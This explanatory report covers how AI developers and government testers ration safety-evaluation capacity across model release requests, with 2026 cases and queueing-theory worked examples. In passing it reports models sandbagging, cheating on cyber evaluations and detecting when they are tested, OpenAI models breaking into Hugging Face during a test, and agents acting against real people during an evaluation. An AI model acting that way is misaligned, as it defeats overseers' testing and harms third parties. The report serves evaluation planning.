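# Scheduling limited safety-evaluation capacity across a stream of AI model release requests

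## The decision to test, release or hold a model

Safety evaluation is the testing a company does before deciding whether to put a large AI model into use. Evaluators give the model questions and tasks, observe what it does, and report whether it could help someone do serious harm (a cyberattack, a biological weapon) or does things nobody asked it to do. The work requires skilled people, computing time and access to the model. A company that produces new versions faster than its evaluators can examine them must decide which to test, how thoroughly, and what to do with the versions still waiting.

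A release request is a request to put a model, or a change to its safeguards, into use inside or outside the company. The model may be new, a checkpoint (a saved state of a model still in training) or a fine-tune (an existing model trained further for some purpose). Safeguards include measures such as the filter that blocks certain answers. A company may make several requests for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model advances.

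Safeguard changes belong on the list because the neural network is only part of what people use. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model from the product (an application that people use) and the system (the product plus its monitoring, staff and users). It points out that a safe model can become dangerous once it is connected to tools such as code execution or payments. So a request may need testing even if the network hasn't changed since it last passed.

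An unsafe release here means one that is unsafe by the developer's own stated criterion, so a laxer criterion gives a lower count of unsafe releases for the same models. Criteria differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the gravest risks, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* definition may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

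### From submission to verdict

The first step is triage, in which someone guesses how much testing a request deserves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers that belong to that industry body, lists the clues: how much computing power the training will use, whether the model is a planned flagship, whether its architecture or algorithms are significantly better, and what kinds of input it handles. Some developers set a threshold of training compute below which a model skips the assessments for dangerous capabilities, unless it has a worrying specialism, such as training on biological sequences. Measurements that take little effort can also reveal a jump in ability during training. An oddly low score may be a reason for more testing too, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

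Automated tests come next. Most are benchmarks, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes as standardised, replicable and typically automated, so that results can be compared across models. The simplest use is a relative capability assessment, in which evaluators compare the new model with one they have already assessed. They can stop there if the new model is weaker than one they judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe and will get the same safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says this takes days and is often sufficient for models behind the frontier and for small improvements.

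OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. People therefore have more work to do when a model scores high.

Much of that work is red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a system behave dangerously so that they can find its faults before others do. Red-teaming is often part of a bottleneck assessment, which tests whether the model supplies a skill that people currently lack and need to cause great harm. If a lack of laboratory skill is what stops a novice from making a biological weapon, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the evaluators receive the candidate model, and longer if the first findings need following up.

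A threat simulation runs through a large part of a dangerous scenario, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. Novices might attempt a simulated sequence of weapon-making steps with and without the model, and the difference in their success measures how much the model helps. The Forum calls such studies extremely resource intensive, doubts that they are feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically instead. That is sensible, but most requests will then be decided without the most direct kind of evidence.

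Outside organisations may also test the model. They bring specialist knowledge and new ideas about how to probe it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, but they may get very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra.

Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before developers decide on a release. A model that fails takes more of the same evaluators' time, and nobody knows at submission how many rounds of testing it will need.

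The people who test a model usually do not decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, with oversight from a board committee. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group may recommend deploying the model, evaluating it further or strengthening the protections. The Frontier Model Forum justifies separating testing from decision-making by saying that it shields evaluators from project pressure.

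For scheduling purposes the possible verdicts come down to four:

- **Release**: the model or change goes into the use that the request asked for.
- **Restricted release**: it goes to fewer people or under tighter limits, for instance to trusted partners or with a low cap on the rate of use, while testing may continue.
- **Hold**: the request stays in the queue until there is more evidence or a better safeguard.
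- **Refuse**: the request is over, and a repaired model has to come back as a new one.

Of the twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain conditions for halting deployment plans. OpenAI faced such a decision with Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger thresholds, in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and tied its release to stronger safeguards. OpenAI gives a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of one it held back.

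OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. A shortage of testing adds risk, but under that rule it can also delay a harmless model or subject it to heavy safeguards, because nobody has had time to show that it is harmless.

### Unequal requests, uneven capacity

Release requests differ in at least four ways that matter to a scheduler, and these differences need not be correlated. First come, first served would be a reasonable rule if requests were alike.

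Release requests differ in how much testing they need. An updated model may need only what OpenAI calls a lighter-touch evaluation, while a much more capable model may go through every stage described above. Requests also differ in the prior chance that the model is unsafe, which is estimated before any testing for that request. This chance is lower for a small change to a well-understood model than for a large one.

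The harm a model would do if unsafe also varies with where it will be deployed. The Frontier Model Forum observes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide deployment to become a serious concern, whereas a model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could do damage inside the company. Being able to modify or withdraw a release quickly helps limit harm that builds up gradually, but does little if the harm happens all at once.

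Delaying a release also has downsides. For a new product, these are mostly lost usefulness and lost revenue. Delaying a safeguard change can reduce safety, because the old, weaker safeguard stays in service while its replacement waits. A scheduler that treats every delay as the cautious choice will mishandle such changes.

Delay can also make completed assessments out of date, because outsiders keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers might treat assessment results as valid only for a limited period. Testing an earlier checkpoint saves time, but the final version may differ, and the Forum says the methods for checking whether it differs too much are not yet reliable.

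Evaluation capacity is the evaluator time, compute and model access available per week. These resources are only partly interchangeable. A virologist cannot take over the cybersecurity tests, and more compute cannot replace either kind of expertise. Evaluators also often want a special version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because determined attackers may get around refusals, and someone has to build that version. Outside assessors need still more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. Those discussions take up OpenAI's staff time.

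### The problem week by week

No developer appears to have published a rule for sharing out this capacity, so the mathematics has to come from elsewhere: from queueing theory, which studies waiting lines, and from online optimisation, which studies decisions that someone must make before the rest of the input arrives. ("Online" in this sense has nothing to do with the internet.)

At the start of each week, the scheduler, which may be a person, a committee or a program, sees the waiting requests. For each one, it has estimates of the remaining work, the chance that the request is unsafe, the harm if it is, and the harm another week's delay would cause. It divides the week's capacity among the requests. After the test results come in, it gives each request one of the four verdicts. Requests it holds are considered again the following week, along with new arrivals. The scheduler must base every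 choice on what has happened so far, without knowing what will arrive next. In the worst case, the people who submit requests may time or describe them to get past the review. The scheduler cannot recover evaluator time it has used, and it can only partly reverse a release.

Nor do the tests settle the matter. The miss probability, *m*, is the chance that an unsafe model passes the tests it was given. If *p* is the prior chance that a request is unsafe, and the rule is to release whatever passes, then the chance that this request becomes an unsafe release is

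*p* × *m*.

If the prior chance that a model is unsafe (*p*) is 2% and tests miss one unsafe model in four (*m* = 0.25), the chance of an unsafe release is *p* × *m* = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or one in 200. Better testing lowers *m*, and repairing the model lowers *p*. Adding *p* × *m* over all the requests that a policy treats this way gives its expected number of unsafe releases. If a model is released untested, *m* is 1.

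A hard gate is one of two kinds of rule that can govern the decision to test, release or hold a model. Under a hard gate, no model is released until it has passed every required test, so a model that the evaluators have not reached must wait, however harmless it looks.

A risk budget is the maximum expected number of unsafe releases that a policy allows per week or per release. The scheduler may release some models after partial testing, as long as the expected number of unsafe releases stays within the budget.

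Any decision rule can be judged on three separate measures, which are how long requests wait, how much value is lost by delaying models or by refusing or restricting safe ones, and how many unsafe models are released. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a company releases every model on the day it is submitted, it has no waiting and loses no value to delay, but it releases every unsafe model it builds. Refusing every model also avoids waiting and prevents unsafe releases, but it loses all the value that the safe models would have provided. The measures also have different units (weeks, value and number of models), so a theorem that bounds waiting time guarantees nothing about safety without a further argument connecting the two.

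### A running example

The following figures are invented. A company has 10 team-weeks of evaluation capacity each week, where a team-week is one evaluation team working for one week with the compute and model access it needs. Requests come in three sizes.

| Type of request | Arrivals per week | Team-weeks each | Team-weeks of work per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (say, a new flagship model) | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |
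| Medium (a substantial fine-tune) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Minor (a small update or safeguard change) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All | 5.25 | | 9 |

The arrival figures are averages, so 0.25 a week means about one major request every four weeks, at irregular intervals. The load is the work that arrives each week divided by the weekly capacity, here 9/10 = 0.9. The backlog is the requested work that evaluators have not yet done.

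The number of requests is a poor guide to this company's workload. Minor requests make up about three quarters of arrivals but a ninth of the work. Major requests are one in 21 arrivals but account for 44% of the work, and a single one would occupy every team for 1.6 weeks. The company also has little spare capacity. If major requests came every 3.2 weeks instead of every four, the arriving work would equal total capacity (a load of exactly 1).

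Treating capacity as a single pool of team-weeks also overstates how much work the company can handle, because it assumes that any team can do any job. Suppose only 2 of the 10 teams can do biology, and that a major request needs 6 of its 16 team-weeks from them and a medium request 1 of its 4. Biology work then arrives at 0.25 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 team-weeks a week, against a capacity of 2. Under a hard gate, the biology backlog grows by an average of half a team-week every week. Meanwhile, the other eight teams have nearly a fifth of their time free, and the company's overall load is still 0.9.

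## How evaluation capacity is rationed in practice

Real developers do not publish figures like those of the invented company above. But launch dates are public, some outside testers have complained to journalists, and the budgets of the main British and American government testers are known. These give a rough picture of how quickly work arrives and what delays the testers.

### How fast the work arrives

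Every launch implies at least one release request, so the number of launches sets a minimum for demand. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June, and OpenAI previewed three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 26 June. By late September, Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 in use and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that three more models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

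That makes ten named models from two companies in six months, or a little under two a month. The releases were unevenly spaced, so a tester able to examine two models a month would have kept up over the half-year but received six weeks of work on a single day, 22 September.

Counting launches also underestimates the number of requests, since the same model may need one review for internal use and another for external use. Some evaluators want to start even earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or during the company's own tests. If he is right, evaluators should test checkpoints during training, which would increase the number of requests even if the number of launches stayed the same.

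A model can also need more safety work after its release. On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that let Fable search for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended the models for everyone. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, which an evaluation plan drawn up on 9 June could not have included. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

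### Which models qualify

Government testers seem to choose models by a coarser rule than the triage that developers use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models by voluntary agreement with their developers, said in 2024 that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. Its director, Henry de Zoete, still described its work similarly in September 2026, when he wrote to a parliamentary committee about testing models that represent capability jumps for the whole industry.

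A threshold that moves with the frontier keeps the number of qualifying models manageable for a small institute as all models improve. But it can exclude a model just behind the frontier that may be as dangerous as last year's leader, which was tested. AISI does not apply the rule strictly. Its 2026 publications include a joint assessment with its American counterpart of Kimi K3, which they found to trail the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

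The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the United States selects models for early government access under Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified test of cyber capability. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release to trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

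Mingyan Liu, who wrote the analysis, objects that no outsider can catch an error. She wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors. She accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but thinks it is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That may be so, but her argument holds only if those staff have time to do the assessments.

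Secrecy also makes planning harder. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. A company cannot tell from public documents whether its next model will need a month of government access or none, though participating developers may know more.

### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers told reporters in July that the pace of releases had left some of them with far less time to test a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share one API endpoint (the connection through which their programs reach the model) with other testers. The developer caps traffic to it, and they reach the cap before they can run large tests.

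These accounts come from people outside the companies, and a developer's own evaluators may have more time and better access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, attributed both the short windows and the limited access to testers' need to stay on good terms with companies, which let them in voluntarily. That need makes it hard for testers to insist on more time.

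Meanwhile, the tests need more computing power than before. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than evaluators typically use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

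AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed a few months later with a broader set of tests. One measure was the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On cyber tasks, the strongest models' estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

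Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed allowance runs out first on the long, difficult tasks that matter most for deciding whether a model is dangerous. AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. If the proportionality holds, the number of tokens needed to test a model at the edge of its ability doubles about as often, growing nearly sixfold in a year. However, newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

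The finding is strongest for tests of cyber, software and mathematics, where a model can check its own work and try again. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing may therefore be urgent for a company's cyber evaluators but of almost no use to some of its other evaluators.

Individual runs are affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and never as much as $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator wants to run 100 tasks ten times each through an endpoint that accepts 2 million tokens a minute. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, the whole set takes at most 21 hours. With a limit of 50 million, it can take more than 17 days, though the bill at AISI's average price would still be an affordable $10,000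 or so. Many runs would finish early, so the actual time would be shorter, but it would still be far more than a tester with a few days and a shared connection can manage. SecureBio had four business days with Astra.

People then have to work out how the model got its score, because the score alone isn't enough. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Chan told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. More computing makes this review a larger job.

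Tests also become less useful over time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

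A finished test may not stay useful for long. AISI had expected to use one of its cyber tests for several months, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes with about $50 of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell the models apart, so they have to spend time building tests instead of running them.

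### What the government testers have

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, separately puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million (some $88 million), which is consistent with that funding ratio. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, so the staff ratio implies about 30 at CAISI.

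It is harder to say how much testing this makes possible. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by about May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. AISI had tested over 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, a British minister said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These totals aren't comparable, because one model may go through several evaluations. AISI's total averages about 1.3 models a month, while Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched about 1.7 a month between April and September 2026. AISI may well work faster now than that average, but it also has models from Google and others to examine, and each model takes more computing to test than it used to.

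Public funding for evaluations adjusts slowly to demand. One American bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but Congress has not taken it up. A second bill has advanced further, but a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee limits it to $20 million. That would be a third more than CAISI has now, while the number of tokens needed for the hardest cyber tests may be growing nearly sixfold a year.

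Capacity can also go to waste. CAISI appears to have tested Mythos or Fable days before the government restricted them, yet Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and advisers. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unpublished results may still help the officials who see them, but other testers cannot build on them, and some will presumably repeat the work.

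### Smaller releases and borrowed results

When there isn't time to finish testing before a launch, a developer can release the model to fewer users at first. OpenAI did this with the GPT-5.6 series at the US government's request, giving it to a small group of trusted partners so that evaluations could take place before the public had access. OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the normal process. After its experience with Fable 5, Anthropic asked for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

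A staggered release gives evaluators more time and is less burdensome than withholding the model from everyone. It protects better against misuse by strangers than against a model that misbehaves on its own, because such a model can misbehave on a partner's computers as easily as anywhere else.

The handling of GPT-5.6 was also rather coarse, because the limited preview covered the whole series even though, by OpenAI's account, only Sol was more capable than the company's earlier models. If so, a scheduler that handled each model separately might have cleared Terra and Luna quickly and spent the remaining time on Sol.

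Clearing release requests quickly would mean relying on relative capability assessments, which reuse results from a model already tested. This probably frees more evaluation capacity than any other method, but AISI's work on computing budgets shows a risk. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a comparison on a small budget can make two models look close when they aren't. In AISI's cyber tests, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes on the small budget, against about 2 hours at the frontier. On the large budget, the figures were about 4 hours and 14 hours, so the gap grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours. Evaluators who want to reuse an old result should check at least once, with a large budget, that the new model stops improving where the old one did. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on that basis, and to predict large-budget results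 from smaller runs.

AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and ends it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. It rations computing within one evaluation but does not choose between models. A later section covers how much testing each model should get.

### Governments taking turns

In September 2026, a dispute broke out over which government should test new models first. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a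 British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, on the grounds that only a set of American organisations had access to it, but AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October a British minister said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had already withdrawn its request. The White House and the two companies had not commented.

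Developers wait longer when testers take turns than when they work at the same time. If American testers used their full 30 days and AISI then took two weeks, a developer that waited for both would wait 44 days, compared with 30 if the tests overlapped fully. If the developer didn't wait for the second tester, that tester would have to work after the release or not at all.

Two institutes testing in parallel slow each other down if they share one rate-limited connection, and both will want to talk to the same engineers. Parallel testing therefore saves the full two weeks only if the developer provides enough access for both. Providing that access costs much less than delaying a launch, so taking turns is hard to defend on grounds of capacity. US officials argued for it on security grounds because they wanted to protect US systems before allies received the models.

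The September order was odd in terms of capacity because it put the country with the smaller civilian testing office first. The National Security Agency and other agencies may have evaluators who do not appear in CAISI's budget, so the United States may be better equipped than that budget suggests. Still, Transformer notes that the companies' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

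### When testing has to stop

Evaluation capacity can disappear suddenly. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. AISI then had its own incident, which it reported in August. It had given AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) internet access during a cyber evaluation, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people unconnected to the task.

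AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists the changes the institute made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation activity. The pause reduced the institute's capacity, and the changes took up more of it because several teams worked on them.

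Some work continued, and on 28 September AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra from simulated supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on). This suggests that a tester that loses its most realistic tests can carry on with safer substitutes. The evidence will be somewhat weaker, because a model may behave differently in a simulation.

The invented company from the previous section shows how long the effects of such a pause can last. Suppose 3 of its 10 teams do cyber work and 2.7 team-weeks of it arrive each week. A four-week halt leaves a backlog of 10.8 team-weeks. When the teams return, they have only 0.3 team-weeks of spare capacity each week, so clearing the backlog takes 36 weeks on average. At a load of 0.9, each week of halted testing takes nine weeks to make up. Under a hard gate, this delays the release of the waiting models. A developer unwilling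 to wait could release with partial evidence, accepting more risk instead of the delay.

### Queues for computing jobs

One part of the work, running benchmarks, does have published queueing rules. In June 2026, the software company Red Hat published a guide to running evaluations with EvalHub, which runs benchmarks on a computer cluster, and Kueue, which controls when each job may start. An administrator gives each team a quota of processors and memory. Jobs that exceed the quota wait, but a team can borrow capacity that another isn't using. The guide's example has three priority levels: 1,000 for validating a production model, 500 for routine evaluations and 100 for experiments.

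By default, jobs run first come, first served, and a higher-priority job does not interrupt a running one. If the administrator switches on preemption, an urgent job can stop a less important one and take its place. EvalHub's jobs do not save their progress, so an interrupted evaluation starts again from the beginning. A 40-hour evaluation that is stopped once, after 30 hours, uses 70 hours of computing in total, and an evaluation can be stopped repeatedly. Red Hat therefore recommends a separate queue for evaluations, with preemption off.

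A team of experts has a milder form of the same problem. Evaluators who drop a half-finished assessment for an urgent one keep their notes, but they may lose access to the model, and the version they were testing may be out of date when they return.

Kueue can count processors and memory, but it can't assess how dangerous a model might be or how valuable a virologist's time is. Somebody has to turn those judgements into a priority number before the software can use them. The guide's example ranks jobs by business purpose, which would put an experimental model at the back of the queue even if it might be dangerous.

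### The missing numbers

No developer is known to have published the order in which it tests its models, and its reasons for changing that order, for its whole evaluation process. The policies and incidents described so far show which models count as risky and, occasionally, which ones a company held back, but not whether a developer tests a flagship model before a fine-tune that is already waiting, or what it does with a safeguard change that arrives in a busy week.

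An outsider who wanted to check whether a company's testing keeps up would need these figures, preferably for each specialism:

- the number of release requests per week, by type, including those for internal use
- the team-weeks that each type takes, with repeat rounds after a failure
- the team-weeks available, and the weeks lost to incidents or missing access
- the time from submission to the start of testing, and from there to the verdict
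- the share of releases that went ahead on partial tests or on another model's results
- the number of serious faults that came to light only after release

The first three figures would measure the load. The waiting times would show whether the company was keeping up, and a spread would be more useful than an average, since an average can hide a few very long waits among many short ones. The last two figures matter because a company can always shorten its queue by testing less. The company could publish all of these without revealing how its models work or what its dangerous-capability tests contain. Some companies might fear that figures on waiting times would hint at launch dates, but publishing them a few months late would largely prevent this.

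## Waiting times and backlogs

A company can estimate how long a request will wait if it knows how much evaluation work arrives each week, how much requests vary in size and how many teams it has. Queueing theory supplies the formulas, though real evaluation work fits their assumptions imperfectly. The calculations below use the invented company from the running example and assume a hard gate, so every request gets its full tests and the order of work affects only delay. A request's wait is the time from submission until testing starts.

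### When a backlog settles

A backlog can settle around a steady average only if the load is below 1, meaning that less work arrives each week than the teams can do. This is called the stability condition, and the running example meets it with a load of 0.9. If 11 team-weeks of work arrived each week instead of 9, the backlog would grow by about one team-week per week, leaving the company roughly 52 team-weeks behind after a year.

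The average wait also keeps growing at a load of exactly 1, although more slowly than at higher loads. Because requests arrive irregularly, the teams sometimes run out of work, and they cannot save the idle time for later. Busy spells add to the backlog, and the teams have no spare capacity to clear it. The average wait does not grow if requests arrive on a fixed timetable and all take the same time.

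The condition applies to long-run averages. A company can recover from a month with a load of 1.5 if quieter months follow. A later section covers these temporary surges.

### Little's law

Little's law connects three averages: the number of requests in the system (*L*), the number that arrive per week (λ), and the time each one spends there (*W*):

*L* = λ × *W*.

The average number of open requests equals the number of requests per week, λ, multiplied by the average time each request is open. John Little published a proof of this in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short version for a period that begins and ends with no requests open. If the number of open requests is plotted over that period, the area under the curve is the total time that all requests were open, because each request adds one to the count for as long as it is in the system.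 Dividing the area by the length of the period gives the average number of open requests, and dividing it by the number of requests gives the average time each was open. The ratio of the first average to the second is the number of requests divided by the length of the period, which is λ.

The proof holds for any order of work, even if arrivals bunch together or speed up during the period. It also holds for a single type of request, so a company can apply it to safeguard changes alone. If a company had 30 requests open on average over a year and received 5 a week, the average request took about 6 weeks from submission to verdict. An outsider who knows any two of these three figures can check what the company says about the third.

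Many reporting periods will begin with a backlog. The law still holds if requests already open count as arrivals, but *W* then includes only the waiting time within the period. A request that waited from October to June adds only 13 weeks to the total for January to March. Short reporting periods therefore make long waits look shorter than they are.

### The average wait

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula can predict the wait from the load, which Little's law cannot, but it needs two further assumptions. Requests must arrive at random at a steady average rate, with no tendency to cluster (a Poisson process). A single server must also handle one request at a time, which here means that all ten teams work on the same request before moving to the next. A major request of 16 team-weeks then takes 1.6 weeks, a medium one 0.4 weeks, and a minor one 0.025 weeks, or about an hour of working time.

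A new request must first wait for the teams to finish any request they are already testing. They are busy with a major request 40% of the time, and on average half of its 1.6 weeks remains, which adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 weeks to the expected delay. Medium requests add 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 weeks, and minor ones add almost nothing. The total, *R*, is about 0.401 weeks.

The new request must also wait for the requests already in line. By Little's law, the average work in line equals the load, ρ, times the average wait. So *W* = *R* + ρ*W*, which rearranges to

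*W* = *R* / (1 − ρ) = 0.401 / 0.1 ≈ 4.0 weeks.

The average request occupies the teams for less than one working day, yet it waits four weeks. Small changes in load also make a large difference. If the mix of requests stays the same and only their number changes, the average waits are:

| Load | Average wait (weeks) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 44 |

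At the original number of requests, hiring an eleventh team would cut the average wait from 4.0 weeks to 1.8. Losing one of the ten would raise the load to 100% of capacity, and the queue would never settle at a stable length. A company that plans to keep its evaluators 90% busy therefore has almost no protection against a resignation or a broken test environment.

The load is not the only cause of the four-week wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write the same formula as a product of congestion, variability and average testing time:

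*W* = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average testing time.

Here *c*² measures how uneven the testing times are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the running example the three factors are 9, 2.6 and 0.171 weeks. If every request took the average time to test, *c*² would be zero and the wait would drop to 0.77 weeks at the same load. Major requests, though rare, account for 80% of *R*.

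Real launches cluster, as the three on 22 September did. Kingman's approximation, which is most accurate when the load is close to 1, accounts for this clustering by replacing the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a similar measure of variation in the gaps between arrivals. That measure is 1 for Poisson arrivals. If it were 4, the average wait would be about 6.3 weeks instead of 4.0. The approximation still assumes that arrivals follow a stable random pattern. A later section covers methods for requests that follow no such pattern.

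The average wait is also a poor guide to the longest waits. In this example, one request in ten arrives when the teams are free and starts at once. By the usual rule of thumb, which treats the other requests' waits as exponentially distributed, about 6% of all requests wait more than 12 weeks.

### Choosing what to test next

So far, the teams have taken requests in order of arrival. Suppose instead that they always take the waiting request with the highest priority but finish whatever they have started. For this case Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the average wait of each class:

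*W* = *R* / ((1 − *A*) × (1 − *B*)),

where *A* is the load from all higher classes and *B* is *A* plus the load of the class itself. The load from higher classes appears in both factors because a request waits for the important work that is already there and also for the important work that arrives while it waits.

If the company tests its smallest requests first, minor requests have no class above them and a load of 0.1, so they wait 0.401/0.9 ≈ 0.45 weeks. Medium requests wait 0.401/(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89 weeks, and major ones 0.401/(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 8.0 weeks. Testing the largest first gives very different results:

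| | First come, first served | Smallest first | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, minor (weeks) | 4.0 | 0.45 | 20.1 |
| Wait, medium (weeks) | 4.0 | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| Wait, major (weeks) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Average over all requests (weeks) | 4.0 | 0.89 | 16.0 |
| Requests waiting | 21 | 4.7 | 84 |
| Work waiting (team-weeks) | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 |

The bottom row, the sum of each class's wait multiplied by its load, is the same for every order. Smallest first gives 0.1 × 0.446 + 0.4 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 8.025 = 3.61 weeks. Largest first gives 0.1 × 20.06 + 0.4 × 3.344 + 0.4 × 0.669 = 3.61 weeks. With ten teams, that is 36.1 team-weeks of work not yet started.

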